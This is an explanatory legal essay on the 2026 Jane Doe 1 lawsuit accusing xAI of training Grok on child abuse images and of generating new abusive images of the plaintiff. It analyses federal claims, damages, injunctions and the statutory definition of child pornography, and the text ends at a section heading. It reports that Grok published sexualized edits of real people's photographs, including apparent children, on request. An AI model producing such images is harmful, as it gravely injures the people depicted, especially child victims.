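# The Jane Doe 1 lawsuit against xAI: its legal claims and the liability questions it raises

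## The lawsuit and what it alleges

On 26 August 2026 a survivor of child sexual abuse sued xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, in the federal court in San Jose, California. She sues under the pseudonym Jane Doe 1. xAI develops Grok, a chatbot that can also generate and edit images and video and is available inside X, the social media platform formerly called Twitter. Doe's central allegations are that xAI trained Grok on images of her abuse and that Grok generated new abusive images of her. The August suit is a proposed class action, so a judge must decide whether Doe may represent other people with similar claims. CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos* puts their number in the thousands.

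Child-protection organizations call such images child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, while federal statutes use the older term child pornography and define it precisely. Doe is suing under Masha's Law, which lets victims of certain federal child-exploitation crimes claim damages of at least $150,000 per violation, according to The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images*. She also wants a jury trial, an order to prevent further harm from Grok, and the destruction of any illegal material xAI holds. Neither xAI nor its parent company commented to reporters when the news broke.

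Doe is suing X.AI Corp. and at least one other defendant, which neither the case caption nor the press coverage identifies. Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026) lists only xAI Corp. *Doe v. xAI* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a machine-written essay that relays the docket entry, gives the fuller caption *Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp. et al.*, No. 5:26-cv-09016, and adds that the case went first to Magistrate Judge Nathanael M. Cousins. The "et al." may refer to X.AI LLC, an affiliate that the plaintiffs in two earlier class actions sued alongside X.AI Corp. It may also refer to X Corp., the company behind the X platform. A family in Arkansas sued all three companies together, according to its lawyers at Potts Law Firm. The identity of the other defendants matters because part of Doe's complaint concerns pictures that appeared on X.

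Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. xAI changed its name to SpaceXAI in July (Michigan Public, 2026), but the older name still appears in the lawsuits and in most writing about them.

### Doe's account

Images of Doe's abuse have circulated online for about two decades. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organization that collects reports of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), identified her as a victim long before Grok existed. Police still find the images, and the federal government notifies her when they do. CyberScoop reported that the notices come through the FBI's Child Exploitation Notification Program. Victims can choose whether to receive these notices, which may continue for life if the images have spread widely.

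She learned about Grok from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which looks for abuse images of known victims and sends removal notices to the sites that carry them. The Centre told her that it had found AI-generated CSAM depicting her. It has also reviewed AI datasets. In one that the website Academic Torrents had offered for download since June 2019, the Centre found more than 120 images of identified or known victims, and it had searched only for material it already knew.

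It is less clear where the new images of Doe turned up. Her lawyers write that CSAM depicting her "has been found on xAI", but xAI is a company, not a website, so they could mean Grok's app, X, or both.

Doe alleges that the data used to train Grok included the old images of her abuse. An image model learns from a very large collection of pictures and text. Software adjusts the model's internal numbers, example by example, until the model can produce pictures that resemble those in the collection. Doe also argues, according to Gizmodo's *Grok Not Only Generates Child Porn but Was Also Trained On It*, that xAI's policy makes public posts on X and anything Grok generates eligible for training. An abusive picture made by Grok could therefore become training data and influence later pictures. The summary of Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* presents this reuse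 as central to the case.

A policy of that kind makes it possible that xAI used such images, but it doesn't establish that xAI used Doe's. Her lawyers give little detail about how the old files would have entered the dataset. Gizmodo called the August suit the first to accuse xAI of training on CSAM, so they have no earlier case making that accusation to draw evidence from.

The other allegation, that "xAI, using Grok, has generated images depicting Plaintiff", does not depend on the training claim. A user can give Grok an existing picture and ask for an altered version, and the likeness then comes from that picture, regardless of the training data. Doe could in principle prove that Grok made new images of her without learning what xAI trained it on.

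Her lawyers' case for these two claims centers on Grok's design. They say xAI built Grok to turn real photographs of identifiable people into sexual content, and they point to its marketing of a "spicy mode" for Grok's video tool. They contrast this with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which largely block requests for sexual images, and they call xAI's safeguards "very weak". They argue that taking down individual pictures can't end the harm while Grok can still make more.

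### What a hash value can show

Doe's lawyers rely heavily on hash values, which are short codes that software computes from image files. The same file always produces the same code, so a company can compare its files' codes with a list of codes for known abuse images and find copies without anyone having to look at them. NCMEC keeps such a list. It also receives the reports that follow a match, because US law requires internet companies, including xAI, to report suspected child sexual exploitation to NCMEC.

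In the simplest kind of hashing, changing a single pixel produces an entirely different code. As Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* explains, perceptual hashing instead produces similar codes for pictures that look similar to a human observer, and a program called PhotoDNA is the best-known version. PhotoDNA still misses edited copies whose codes differ too much from the original's, and it can't catch an image that nobody has identified before, according to a 2024 post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Will Biometric Privacy Laws Undermine the Fight Against CSAM?*

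Matches can also be wrong. The law firm Perkins Coie described a case in which Verizon reported a customer's stored pictures to NCMEC after an "unconfirmed" match. The customer said they were lawful pictures of adults. Under the ruling, a provider that reports such a match without checking it could still face a claim.

Hash values could help Doe support her training allegation. Investigators have known the hash values of her images for years, so if xAI kept its training data, someone could search it for matches. The search would find any exact copies but might miss edited ones.

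Hash values help much less with the new images. CyberScoop reported an allegation that Doe's hash values have shown up in deepfakes made with Grok, but it is hard to see how that would ordinarily happen. A newly generated picture has its own hash value, which would match an old one only if the new picture were nearly a copy of the old picture. Otherwise, an analyst or a different kind of software has to recognize the person in it.

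### Grok inside X

According to KQED, a user could reply to someone's photograph on X, tag Grok and ask for a change, and Grok would publicly post the altered picture. The person in the photograph didn't have to agree or even know. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* that one woman posted a fully clothed picture of herself on 2 January 2026 and found the next day that Grok had published a sexualized version. Another plaintiff told the court that Grok had posted at least six altered images of her within two days.

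xAI opened the image feature to everyone in December 2025. Doe's lawyers trace the surge that followed to late that month, when Musk asked Grok for a picture of himself in a bikini. By one estimate, which they cite, Grok produced more than 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days to 8 January.

xAI then cut access back in steps. KQED dates the first restriction to 8 January. Intelligibberish's *Tennessee Teens Sue xAI Over AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from a little-known site, has xAI limiting the feature to paying users on 9 January and adding technical limits on 14 January, so the exact days deserve some caution. Doe's objection is to the order of events: she says that xAI's initial response was to put image generation behind a subscription when it could have switched it off. On 14 January Musk wrote on X that he was "not aware of any naked underage images" from Grok. In its report on the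 August suit, Gizmodo wrote that "spicy mode" was still available, with more restrictions.

### The January and March suits

Two earlier proposed class actions against xAI went to the same court, and the March suit's first plaintiff is also called Jane Doe 1.

The plaintiffs in the January suit over sexualized deepfakes accuse xAI of profiting from demand for nonconsensual sexual images, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2026) names X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC as defendants. The March suit's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) names the same two companies, but its plaintiffs initially gave a different account. The person who made the images of them had used neither Grok nor X, according to Michigan Public's March report (2026). He had used another app, which the plaintiffs say ran on xAI's model. Their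 lawyers at Lieff Cabraser (2026) argue that xAI profited by licensing its technology to such apps.

In July the March plaintiffs widened their case. Lieff Cabraser announced two new plaintiffs, who say that Grok itself was used to make the images in their cases, and a new defendant, the image-model developer Stability AI. One of the new plaintiffs alleges that a relative used Grok to make about 7,000 sexually explicit images. The amended complaint also alleges that Stability AI trained its openly released models on CSAM.

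| | January suit | March suit | August suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | 23 January 2026 | 16 March 2026 | 26 August 2026 |
| Number | 5:26-cv-00772 | 5:26-cv-02246 | 5:26-cv-09016 |
| Plaintiffs | Four people, three of them users of X | Three Tennessee teenagers; two more people since July | A survivor of past abuse |
| Main complaint | Sexualized deepfakes by Grok | CSAM made from ordinary photographs, through another app or Grok | Training on real abuse images, and new images of the victim |
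| Defendants | X.AI Corp., X.AI LLC | X.AI Corp., X.AI LLC; Stability AI since July | X.AI Corp. and at least one other |

Doe's case differs from that of the teenagers in the March suit, who say that someone turned innocent photographs of them into abuse images. The images that Doe says xAI used were already CSAM.

xAI may contest her pseudonym, as it has before. Law360's *DOE v. X.AI Corp. et al* (2026) shows that in May the company asked the court to make the January plaintiffs use their real names. Kim (2026) reported in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* that the judge refused on 30 July and found their fear of retaliation reasonable.

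### How a federal civil case proceeds

A civil case starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out what she believes happened and which laws she believes the defendant broke. Nobody has tested those allegations yet. The defendant can answer them one by one, but a large company will usually file a motion to dismiss first.

On that motion, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would give the plaintiff a legal claim. If Doe wins at this stage, she will have shown that the conduct she alleges would be illegal, but she will still have to prove that it happened. The judge does not have to accept bare conclusions, and the alleged facts must be specific enough to make the claim plausible. xAI has itself lost under this rule as a plaintiff. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that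 Judge Rita F. Lin, of the same federal district, dismissed xAI's trade-secrets suit against OpenAI in February 2026 and again in June, the second time without leave to amend, because xAI had not alleged enough to show misappropriation. Doe's thin account of the training data looks like the part of her complaint most open to the same objection.

If the claims survive, the case moves to discovery, in which each side can demand documents and data from the other and question witnesses under oath. This would be Doe's first real chance to find out what xAI trained Grok on, because outsiders can't inspect the dataset. Discovery would also be difficult, because the evidence may be contraband. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama faced this problem in a class action over videos on Pornhub, where abuse images might be relevant evidence but federal law prohibits such material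 even when it matters to a lawsuit.

Class certification usually comes after some discovery. The judge decides whether the members of the proposed class have enough in common for one person to represent them all. Until then, Doe represents only herself. If the judge refuses to certify the class, Doe can still pursue her own claims, but the other members would have to sue separately.

Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, by arguing that the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts that matter. Many cases settle around this point. If this one doesn't, a jury would hear the evidence, and Doe would have to persuade it that her account is more likely true than not. That is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, which a prosecutor would need to convict someone of the same conduct.

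## The federal and California claims and what each requires

Doe's principal claims are federal. Hetzscholdt lists them as Masha's Law (18 U.S.C. 2255), section 2252A, and the separate right to sue in section 2252A(f). Most of section 2252A defines crimes, which a private person can't prosecute and can sue over only if a statute allows it. Masha's Law and subsection (f) each allow such a suit, so Doe has two ways to bring a civil claim over the same alleged crimes. The two differ in who may sue and in what a court must award.

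Hetzscholdt doesn't number the counts or match each alleged crime to one of them. The March plaintiffs pleaded production, distribution and possession of CSAM as separate claims, according to Law360's *Grok Makes Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say*. Doe's lawyers may have done the same, or they may have grouped the alleged crimes into one count per statute. This choice would change little about what she has to prove, but it could affect how she counts violations when she asks for money.

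Neither Hetzscholdt nor the news reports in The Star, CyberScoop and Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026) mention a claim under California law. Hetzscholdt lists only the principal claims, so the list could omit a lesser one. But on the available evidence, Doe has pleaded no California statute, even as a ground for an injunction.

### The crimes behind the claims

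Doe has to show that xAI committed at least one crime that the two civil remedies cover. No prosecutor needs to have charged xAI first. Four of the crimes in section 2252A fit the conduct she alleges:

- Receiving or distributing child pornography, under subsection (a)(2). Receipt would cover collecting her old images for training, and distribution would cover posting new ones on X.
- Possessing it, under subsection (a)(5)(B). This could apply to a training dataset or to stored outputs.
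- Producing an altered image of an identifiable minor with intent to distribute it, or distributing one, under subsection (a)(7). Congress added this crime in 2008, long before image generators, but it is the closest match for a tool that edits photographs of real people.
- Transporting child pornography, under subsection (a)(1), which includes sending it over the internet.

For each of these, the material must meet the federal definition of child pornography, and the defendant must have acted "knowingly". Doe can't win just by showing that xAI carelessly failed to screen its data or block more requests, although weak safeguards could help her persuade a jury that xAI knew what would happen.

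Federal criminal statutes apply to companies like xAI because they cover "whoever" commits the act, and Congress has defined that word to include corporations. Margaret Mabie of Marsh Law Firm, one of Doe's lawyers, says that generating, keeping or sharing the files is illegal whether or not an algorithm is involved, according to Tech Times UK. The statutes contain no exception for algorithms, but Doe still has to show that people at xAI met the "knowingly" element, because software can't have a guilty state of mind.

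### Masha's Law

In 1986, Congress created a remedy for "any minor who is a victim", with minimum damages of $50,000. Masha's Law, part of the Adam Walsh Child Protection and Safety Act of 2006, tripled the minimum to $150,000 and changed the wording to cover a person who "while a minor, was a victim" of a listed crime. CyberScoop incorrectly dates Masha's Law to 2018.

Congress amended the statute in 2018 in ways that benefit Doe. The amendments replaced minimum damages with liquidated damages, a fixed sum that a plaintiff can take instead of proving her losses, and allowed punitive damages and court orders. In 2022 Congress abolished the deadline for suing, except for people whose time had already run out. The conduct Doe alleges is too recent for that exception to apply.

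Under the current text of Masha's Law, Doe must prove that xAI committed a listed crime, that she was a victim of it while a minor, and that she suffered personal injury as a result. The listed crimes include violations of section 2252A, sex trafficking, and several other offenses against children. The law has no mental-state requirement of its own and uses that of the underlying crime, so for section 2252A Doe must again prove knowledge.

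Personal injury doesn't have to be physical. In *Doe v. Boland* (2012), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld awards of $150,000 each to two girls whose stock photographs a lawyer had altered into sexual images. He had used the images as exhibits while defending people accused of child pornography crimes. The court didn't require either girl to prove a financial loss. It treated the harm that such images do to a child's reputation and emotional well-being as sufficient injury.

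That reasoning fits Doe's claim about new images better than her claim about training. A false abusive picture of a real person is much like what the lawyer made, whereas perhaps no one looked at a copy of an old image inside a dataset. Doe could answer that the law has long treated possession of abuse images as harmful to the child in them, and that the harm grows when the victim learns another party has them.

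### "While a minor, was a victim"

Everything Doe accuses xAI of doing happened after she became an adult. Masha's Law clearly allows an adult to sue over crimes committed during her childhood, but it is less clear whether she can sue over a crime involving her images that was committed years later.

xAI could argue that she can't. On the narrow reading, "while a minor" fixes when the crime must have happened, so a person has a claim only against those who wronged her before she turned 18. The rest of the sentence gives this reading some support. Congress wrote that the *injury* may occur at any age, "regardless of whether" the person was still a minor, but it included no such phrase about the *violation*. A judge who reads statutes closely might conclude that Congress relaxed the timing of one and deliberately left the other alone.

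On the broad reading, the phrase describes the person in the picture. She was a minor when someone made the original image, and anyone who later copies or distributes it commits a crime against the child it shows. The narrow reading would have a strange result. If one person traded the file just before the victim's 18th birthday and another traded it just after, she could sue only the first. Abuse images can circulate for decades, so most of the trading could happen after she turned 18, and she could not sue over any of it.

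Mabie's comments about the case rely on a similar idea. She told the Guardian, in a report the Irish Examiner carried as *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*, that the link to a known series shows an identifiable victim who "was a real child in the photo". This establishes that Doe was a victim while a minor, but it leaves open whether she was a victim of xAI's alleged crime while a minor. The statute requires her injury to result from "such violation", meaning the same violation she was a victim of as a minor.

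Two court decisions help her, though neither settles the point. The first is *Elden v. Nirvana* (2023), from the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the judge in San Jose. Spencer Elden, the naked baby on the cover of Nirvana's 1991 album *Nevermind*, sued under Masha's Law in 2021, when he was 30. The trial judge dismissed the case because he had missed what was then a ten-year deadline. The Ninth Circuit revived it, holding that each republication of child pornography may cause a new personal injury, much as a second printing of a libel can, so Elden could sue over releases from the previous ten years. In 2025 the trial judge ruled on a separate question, finding that the photograph wasn't child pornography.

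The deadline disputed in *Elden* no longer exists, but the case still helps Doe because Elden was at least 20 at every release the Ninth Circuit allowed him to sue over. If "while a minor" is read narrowly, none of those releases could have supported a claim. However, the court decided the appeal on timing, so xAI can argue that the phrase's meaning is still open. xAI can also argue that Elden complained about the same photograph each time, whereas Doe complains partly about pictures that didn't exist when she was a child.

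The Supreme Court decided the other case, *Paroline v. United States*, in 2014. It concerned a man convicted of possessing abuse images, including two of a woman whose uncle had abused her as a child. The justices accepted that she was a victim of his crime, although he took no part in the abuse and was one of a great many people with copies. That supports the view that every new possessor does fresh harm. But the ruling interpreted a different statute, on restitution in criminal cases, which doesn't contain the words "while a minor".

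The new images raise a further complication because federal law defines an identifiable minor to include an adult "whose image as a minor was used" to make a picture. Congress therefore expected that altering an old photograph of someone who is now an adult could be a crime. It would be odd to make that a crime and then deny the person in the photograph a remedy under Masha's Law. Still, xAI could reply that Congress wrote the definition and the remedy separately and gave only the remedy an age condition.

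The broad reading seems better, and *Elden* makes it more likely to succeed in California than elsewhere. It is safest for the old images, since Doe's claim over the new ones asks the court to go a step further than *Elden* did.

### The wider right to sue in section 2252A(f)

If the narrow reading prevails, Doe can still sue under section 2252A(f), which Congress enacted in 2003. It allows suits by "any person aggrieved" by the crimes in section 2252A and sets no age condition. A woman whose childhood images someone used last year easily fits those words. She still has to prove the crime, including the knowledge it requires, and show that it harmed her.

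Section 2252A(f) is open to more plaintiffs than Masha's Law, but its award is less certain. A plaintiff who wins under Masha's Law "shall recover" her actual damages or the fixed sum. Under section 2252A(f), a court "may award appropriate relief", which includes compensatory and punitive damages, injunctions and legal fees, but there is no fixed sum as an alternative.

Doe would then have to put a value on the harm that xAI itself did. Her images had circulated for years before xAI existed, so she would have to separate the distress caused by Grok from the distress caused by everyone else who has traded them. The victim in *Paroline* faced the same difficulty. She sought nearly $3.4 million from a man who had two images of her, and the Supreme Court held that he owed only an amount that reflected his own part in her losses, but it gave no formula for calculating that amount. New images would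 make the task easier for Doe, because she could point to specific pictures that only xAI and its users had made.

Section 2252A(f) also sets no deadline for suing. A general federal rule gives plaintiffs four years to sue under statutes passed since late 1990 that set no other limit. Doe should meet that deadline, since xAI was founded in 2023 and she sued in August 2026.

| | Masha's Law (section 2255) | Section 2252A(f) |
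|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | A person who, "while a minor, was a victim" of a listed crime | "Any person aggrieved" by a crime in section 2252A |
| What she must prove | The crime, and personal injury resulting from it | The crime, and harm resulting from it |
| Mental state | Knowledge, taken from section 2252A | Knowledge, taken from section 2252A |
| Compensation | Actual damages or $150,000 | Whatever loss she proves |
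| Punitive damages | At the court's discretion | At the court's discretion |
| Injunction | At the court's discretion | At the court's discretion |
| Legal fees for a winning plaintiff | Required | At the court's discretion |
| Deadline | None | Probably four years |

Pleading both statutes protects Doe against losing on one of them. It doesn't entitle her to be paid twice for the same harm.

### What the $150,000 covers

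Under Masha's Law, a plaintiff who wins can recover $150,000 without proving any loss, or her actual damages instead if they are higher. The Star's report that victims can recover "at least" $150,000 is therefore roughly right. Its phrase "per violation" is doubtful, because the law provides the sum to a person who was the victim of "a violation" and does not say that she can collect it again for each further one.

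The leading decision is *Prewett v. Weems* (2014), also from the Sixth Circuit. The defendant had made several abusive videos of one child, and the court held that the $150,000 minimum applied once, not to each violation. At that time the law deemed every victim to have suffered damages "of no less than $150,000", and the judges read this as a minimum for a victim's total damages.

Congress removed that sentence in 2018, so Doe can argue that *Prewett* interpreted words that are no longer in the statute. She can also argue that *Prewett* doesn't bind a court in California. Finally, she can argue that each crime is a separate wrong, for which she could have filed a separate suit and recovered $150,000 in each.

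xAI has the stronger answer. The current text offers a choice between "the actual damages such person sustains" and $150,000. Actual damages are a total for the person, so the alternative is most naturally a total as well. Congress also knows how to write a rule that multiplies. The federal law on unwanted telephone calls, for example, gives people $500 "for each such violation". Nothing similar appears in Masha's Law, and Congress didn't add it in 2018, four years after *Prewett*.

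Suppose Doe proves that xAI unlawfully made and published ten images of her, and she chooses the fixed sum. She recovers $150,000 if the sum applies once per plaintiff, $1.5 million if it applies to each image, and $3 million if making an image and publishing it count as two violations.

Now suppose she can also prove $400,000 in actual losses, such as therapy costs and lost earnings. She would take the $400,000 on the per-plaintiff reading, because it exceeds the fixed sum, but the $1.5 million on the per-image reading.

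If damages depended on the number of violations, courts would have to decide what counts as one. Ten files in one dataset might be ten acts of possession or one, and a user who asks for ten variations of a picture may have caused ten crimes or one. Courts can avoid these questions by following *Prewett*, which is a practical reason to do so. The safest estimate of Doe's recovery is therefore $150,000, or her actual damages if she can prove more, plus legal fees and any punitive award.

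### Punitive damages

Doe also wants punitive damages, according to Hetzscholdt. A court can add these to compensation to punish a defendant and deter others. Neither statute defines the conduct that justifies them, but federal courts generally look for malice or reckless indifference to other people's rights.

Doe's allegations about Grok's design matter most here because they could persuade a jury that a violation was more than an isolated failure. She would still have to prove the violation by other means, since marketing "spicy mode" and putting image generation behind a subscription don't by themselves prove that xAI knowingly made an illegal picture of her.

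She also relies on the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group that produced the estimate of 3 million sexualized images. According to Hetzscholdt, its researchers randomly sampled 20,000 of Grok's roughly 4.62 million image posts. From that sample, they estimated that Grok had published about 23,338 photorealistic sexualized images of people who appeared to be children, with a likely range of 17,099 to 30,039.

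The estimate is good evidence that the problem was widespread but weaker evidence of crime, because the researchers judged age by appearance and counted sexualized images, a broader category than child pornography. For punitive damages, the timing may matter more than the total, because xAI's conduct after it learned of the surge would be better evidence of indifference than a failure to foresee it.

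Hetzscholdt also reports that the complaint quotes text from Grok acknowledging "safeguard lapses". This text deserves little weight unless someone at xAI wrote or approved it, because a chatbot can produce an apology for almost anything on request, and the text doesn't show what the company's staff knew.

The Constitution limits punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. If a court used the fixed $150,000 as the base, for example, a multiple of nine would allow $1.35 million in punitive damages. A judge might not accept that base, however, because it doesn't measure actual harm.

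### The orders Doe wants

Damages wouldn't stop Grok from producing another image, so Doe asks the court to bar xAI from generating, possessing or transporting CSAM, according to Tech Times UK. These three prohibitions closely follow the crimes in section 2252A.

This closeness could be a problem because federal courts require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what the defendant must do or stop doing, and they are wary of orders that merely repeat the law. xAI already has a legal duty not to possess CSAM, so an order would have more practical effect if it required particular measures, such as checking training files against lists of hash values for known CSAM or blocking sexual edits of photographs of real people.

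Doe must also show that she faces a real risk of future harm. The Supreme Court set that requirement in *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983). It held that a man whom police had choked could seek damages but not an order against chokeholds, because he couldn't show that police were likely to choke him again. Doe's position is better than his because her old images are still circulating and, she argues, a model trained on them could reproduce her likeness at any time. xAI could respond that its restrictions since January have made a repetition unlikely, so Grok's safeguards at the time of the ruling would matter a great deal.

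The remaining request is for an order to destroy material, and press accounts differ on what it would cover. Daily Journal describes an order to destroy the CSAM that xAI allegedly generated, while The Star says it would cover any illegal material the company holds. Only the broader order would cover old abuse images in a training dataset. It is harder to say whether a court could also order xAI to destroy a model trained on such images, because a model isn't a collection of pictures in the ordinary sense.

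Doe needs the training data to prove that her images were in it, so destroying it early could eliminate her best evidence. It would be more sensible for the court to order xAI to preserve the data under strict controls, let qualified people search it, and order its destruction at the end of the case.

### What California law could add

Without a California claim, Doe depends heavily on proving knowledge. The March plaintiffs have more ways to win. According to Law360, they pleaded strict liability and violations of California's right of publicity and Unfair Competition Law alongside their federal claims.

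Strict liability would make the largest difference because a person injured by a defective product can recover from its maker without showing that the maker knew of the defect or was careless. The argument would be that Grok's design was defective because it could turn photographs of children into sexual images. What xAI knew about any particular picture would matter much less, though xAI could dispute whether software of this kind is a product.

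California's right of publicity, in section 3344 of the Civil Code, bars anyone from knowingly using another person's name, photograph or likeness in products or advertising without consent. It mainly addresses commercial exploitation. A successful plaintiff recovers the greater of her actual damages or $750, plus profits from the use. The losing side pays the winner's legal fees, even if the winner is the defendant.

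The Unfair Competition Law allows suits over unlawful or unfair business practices, so a plaintiff can base a claim on a violation of another law. Private plaintiffs can obtain an injunction and the return of money or property, but not damages. They must also have lost money or property, a requirement that is hard to meet for someone whose injury is emotional. Doe would gain little from this claim, since both federal statutes already allow injunctions.

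California also has a statute on sexual deepfakes, section 1708.86 of the Civil Code. It lets a person sue anyone who creates and intentionally discloses sexually explicit material depicting her, if the creator knew or reasonably should have known that she didn't consent. "Should have known" is easier to prove than actual knowledge, but Doe would still have to show that xAI, rather than a user, created and disclosed the picture.

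Her lawyers may have had good reasons to rely only on federal law. The proposed class covers people throughout the United States, and claims under one state's law can lead to a dispute over whether that law protects residents of other states. Federal rules also let a plaintiff amend her complaint once without permission, up to 21 days after the defendant answers or moves to dismiss, so her lawyers could leave California claims out of the first version and still add them later.

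## Which altered images the law treats as child pornography

Both of Doe's federal claims require images that meet the definition of child pornography in 18 U.S.C. 2256(8). Her old images plainly meet it. Whether the new ones do depends on what each picture shows and how it was made.

### Three ways to meet the definition

The definition, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, covers photographs, videos and computer-generated pictures of "sexually explicit conduct" that fit at least one of three branches:

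- Branch (A) covers an image whose production involved a real minor engaging in that conduct, such as a photograph of abuse.
- Branch (B) covers a digital or computer-generated image that shows a minor engaging in the conduct or is "indistinguishable" from one that does. "Indistinguishable" means that an ordinary viewer would conclude that the minor was real. Drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings don't meet that test.
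- Branch (C) covers an image that someone created or altered so that an "identifiable minor" appears to be engaging in the conduct.

Branch (C) matters most for a tool like Grok. It doesn't require that any abuse took place, and its text doesn't require that the picture look like a real photograph, so a fairly crude edit could qualify if the child is recognizable.

### How an adult can be an identifiable minor

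To count as an identifiable minor, a person must have been under 18 when the picture was made or altered, or her "image as a minor" must have been used to make it. She must also be recognizable as an actual person by her face, likeness or another distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark. The definition doesn't require proof of her identity, but Doe must show that a picture depicts her to get damages for it.

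Suppose a woman is 35, and someone turns a photograph of her at age nine into a sexual image. She counts as an identifiable minor for that image, even though she is now an adult. If the person instead starts with a photograph of her at 35 and makes her look like a child, branch (B) might still apply, but branch (C) doesn't, because she was an adult when the image was made and no childhood picture was used.

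Doe's case is harder if no user gave Grok a childhood picture and the likeness came only from training. xAI could argue that a model learns from so many pictures that it doesn't "use" any one of them to create a particular output. Doe could answer that the statute sets no minimum degree of use, and that a model can't reproduce a stranger's childhood face without having learned it from somewhere.

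She may not need to win that argument. If a picture recognizably shows her as a child, the likeness probably came from a childhood image that a user uploaded or that was in Grok's training data. The main alternatives are an adult photograph altered to make her look younger or a coincidental resemblance. xAI could also dispute whether she is recognizable, since few people outside law enforcement and child-protection groups know her images. Congress didn't specify who must be able to recognize the person.

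### What counts as sexually explicit conduct

Every branch requires sexually explicit conduct. The general definition covers actual or simulated intercourse, bestiality, masturbation, sadistic or masochistic abuse, and the "lascivious exhibition" of the anus, genitals or pubic area. Branch (B) uses a narrower definition. The image must generally either be graphic, meaning that part of the genitals or pubic area is visible, or show simulated conduct in a lascivious way.

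Most of the difficulty lies in the word "lascivious". Courts usually start with six factors from *United States v. Dost*, a 1986 decision by a federal trial court in California. As Judge Pregerson explained in *Shoemaker v. Taylor* (2013), a Ninth Circuit decision, the factors are:

- whether the picture focuses on the child's genitals or pubic area
- whether the setting is sexually suggestive
- whether the pose or clothing is unnatural for a child of that age
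- whether the child is clothed, partly clothed or nude
- whether the child appears coy or willing to engage in sexual activity
- whether the picture's maker intended or designed it to arouse the viewer

No fixed number of factors makes an image lascivious. The Ninth Circuit calls the factors "neither exclusive nor conclusive" and treats lasciviousness as a question of fact that ordinary jurors can decide. Nudity alone isn't enough, and the Supreme Court has held that it is protected expression. Judges often give the example of a family snapshot of a child in the bath.

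The D.C. Circuit declined to adopt the factors in *United States v. Hillie* (2022) and asked instead whether the child, or someone else in the picture, displays sexual desire. That test would exclude many pictures in which a child is doing something ordinary. But the court in San Jose must follow the Ninth Circuit. Litigants elsewhere still argue over the factors, as they did in *United States v. Mercer-Kinser* (2025), a Sixth Circuit appeal that the State Bar of Michigan summarized.

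Under the more common approach, the child does not have to do anything sexual. In *United States of America v. Clifford Laverne Mecham, Jr* (2020), a Fifth Circuit decision, Judge Costa gave the example of a man who secretly filmed his stepdaughters in a bathroom and cropped the images to make them sexual. The court upheld the man's conviction. The same reasoning could apply to a person who uses software to make an ordinary photograph sexual.

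A picture's context carries limited weight in deciding whether it is child pornography. In *Shoemaker*, a prosecutor told the jury that innocent photographs of naked children could become child pornography because the defendant displayed them on a pornographic website. The Ninth Circuit held that this argument was an error because context can't be the principal consideration, but it upheld the convictions because it found that the pictures met several *Dost* factors by themselves. Doe therefore can't rely on "spicy mode" marketing or lewd comments under a post to turn an innocuous output into child pornography.

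### Four test cases

The table applies the definition to four kinds of picture, assuming that each looks like a photograph.

| Picture | Branch (A) | Branch (B) | Branch (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new sexually explicit image derived from a record of real abuse | Disputed | Yes | Yes, if the child is recognizable |
| A clothed photograph of a child altered to explicit nudity | No | Yes, if lascivious | Yes, if lascivious and the child is recognizable |
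| A clothed photograph of a child altered to swimwear | No | Rarely | Rarely |
| An invented child, resembling nobody, in sexually explicit conduct | No | Yes | No |

For an image derived from a record of abuse, the dispute over branch (A) is about how closely the new picture must depend on the old one. If someone edits a photograph of abuse, producing the result naturally counts as involving a real child's abuse, but that description fits less well if a model merely learned from the photograph among a vast number of others. Branch (A) doesn't require the finished picture to show a child, so on a loose reading, every sexual image from such a model could be child pornography, including images of adults. A court would probably resist that conclusion. Branch (C) is the safer basis for Doe's claim because it concerns the person in the finished picture, which avoids this problem.

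A clothed photograph altered to show explicit nudity fits branch (C) well, but a court must still decide whether the picture is lascivious. The alteration is some evidence that it is, because the sixth *Dost* factor concerns the maker's intent and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for undressing a child in a photograph. A defendant would have a stronger argument that the picture isn't lascivious if the child kept an ordinary pose and expression. The general definition's list of body parts omits breasts, so toplessness alone doesn't qualify a picture.

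A plaintiff has a harder case when the altered image shows her in swimwear. Clothing doesn't automatically put a picture outside the definition. Congress declared in 1994, in a note to section 2252, that an "exhibition" need not involve nudity or even visible outlines under clothing, so a picture that concentrated on a child's pubic area could be lascivious even if she wore a swimsuit. But an altered photograph of a child standing on a beach in a swimsuit would ordinarily fall outside all three branches of the definition. It might humiliate her just as much, and she might have a claim under some other law, but it isn't child pornography merely because someone made it without her consent.

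The image of the invented child meets only branch (B), and a cartoon of such a child wouldn't meet any branch. No real person appears in the image, so normally nobody can sue over it under Masha's Law. A count of Grok's illegal images could therefore overstate the size of any case against xAI, because it could include many that give no individual a claim for damages.

### What the Supreme Court left standing in 2002

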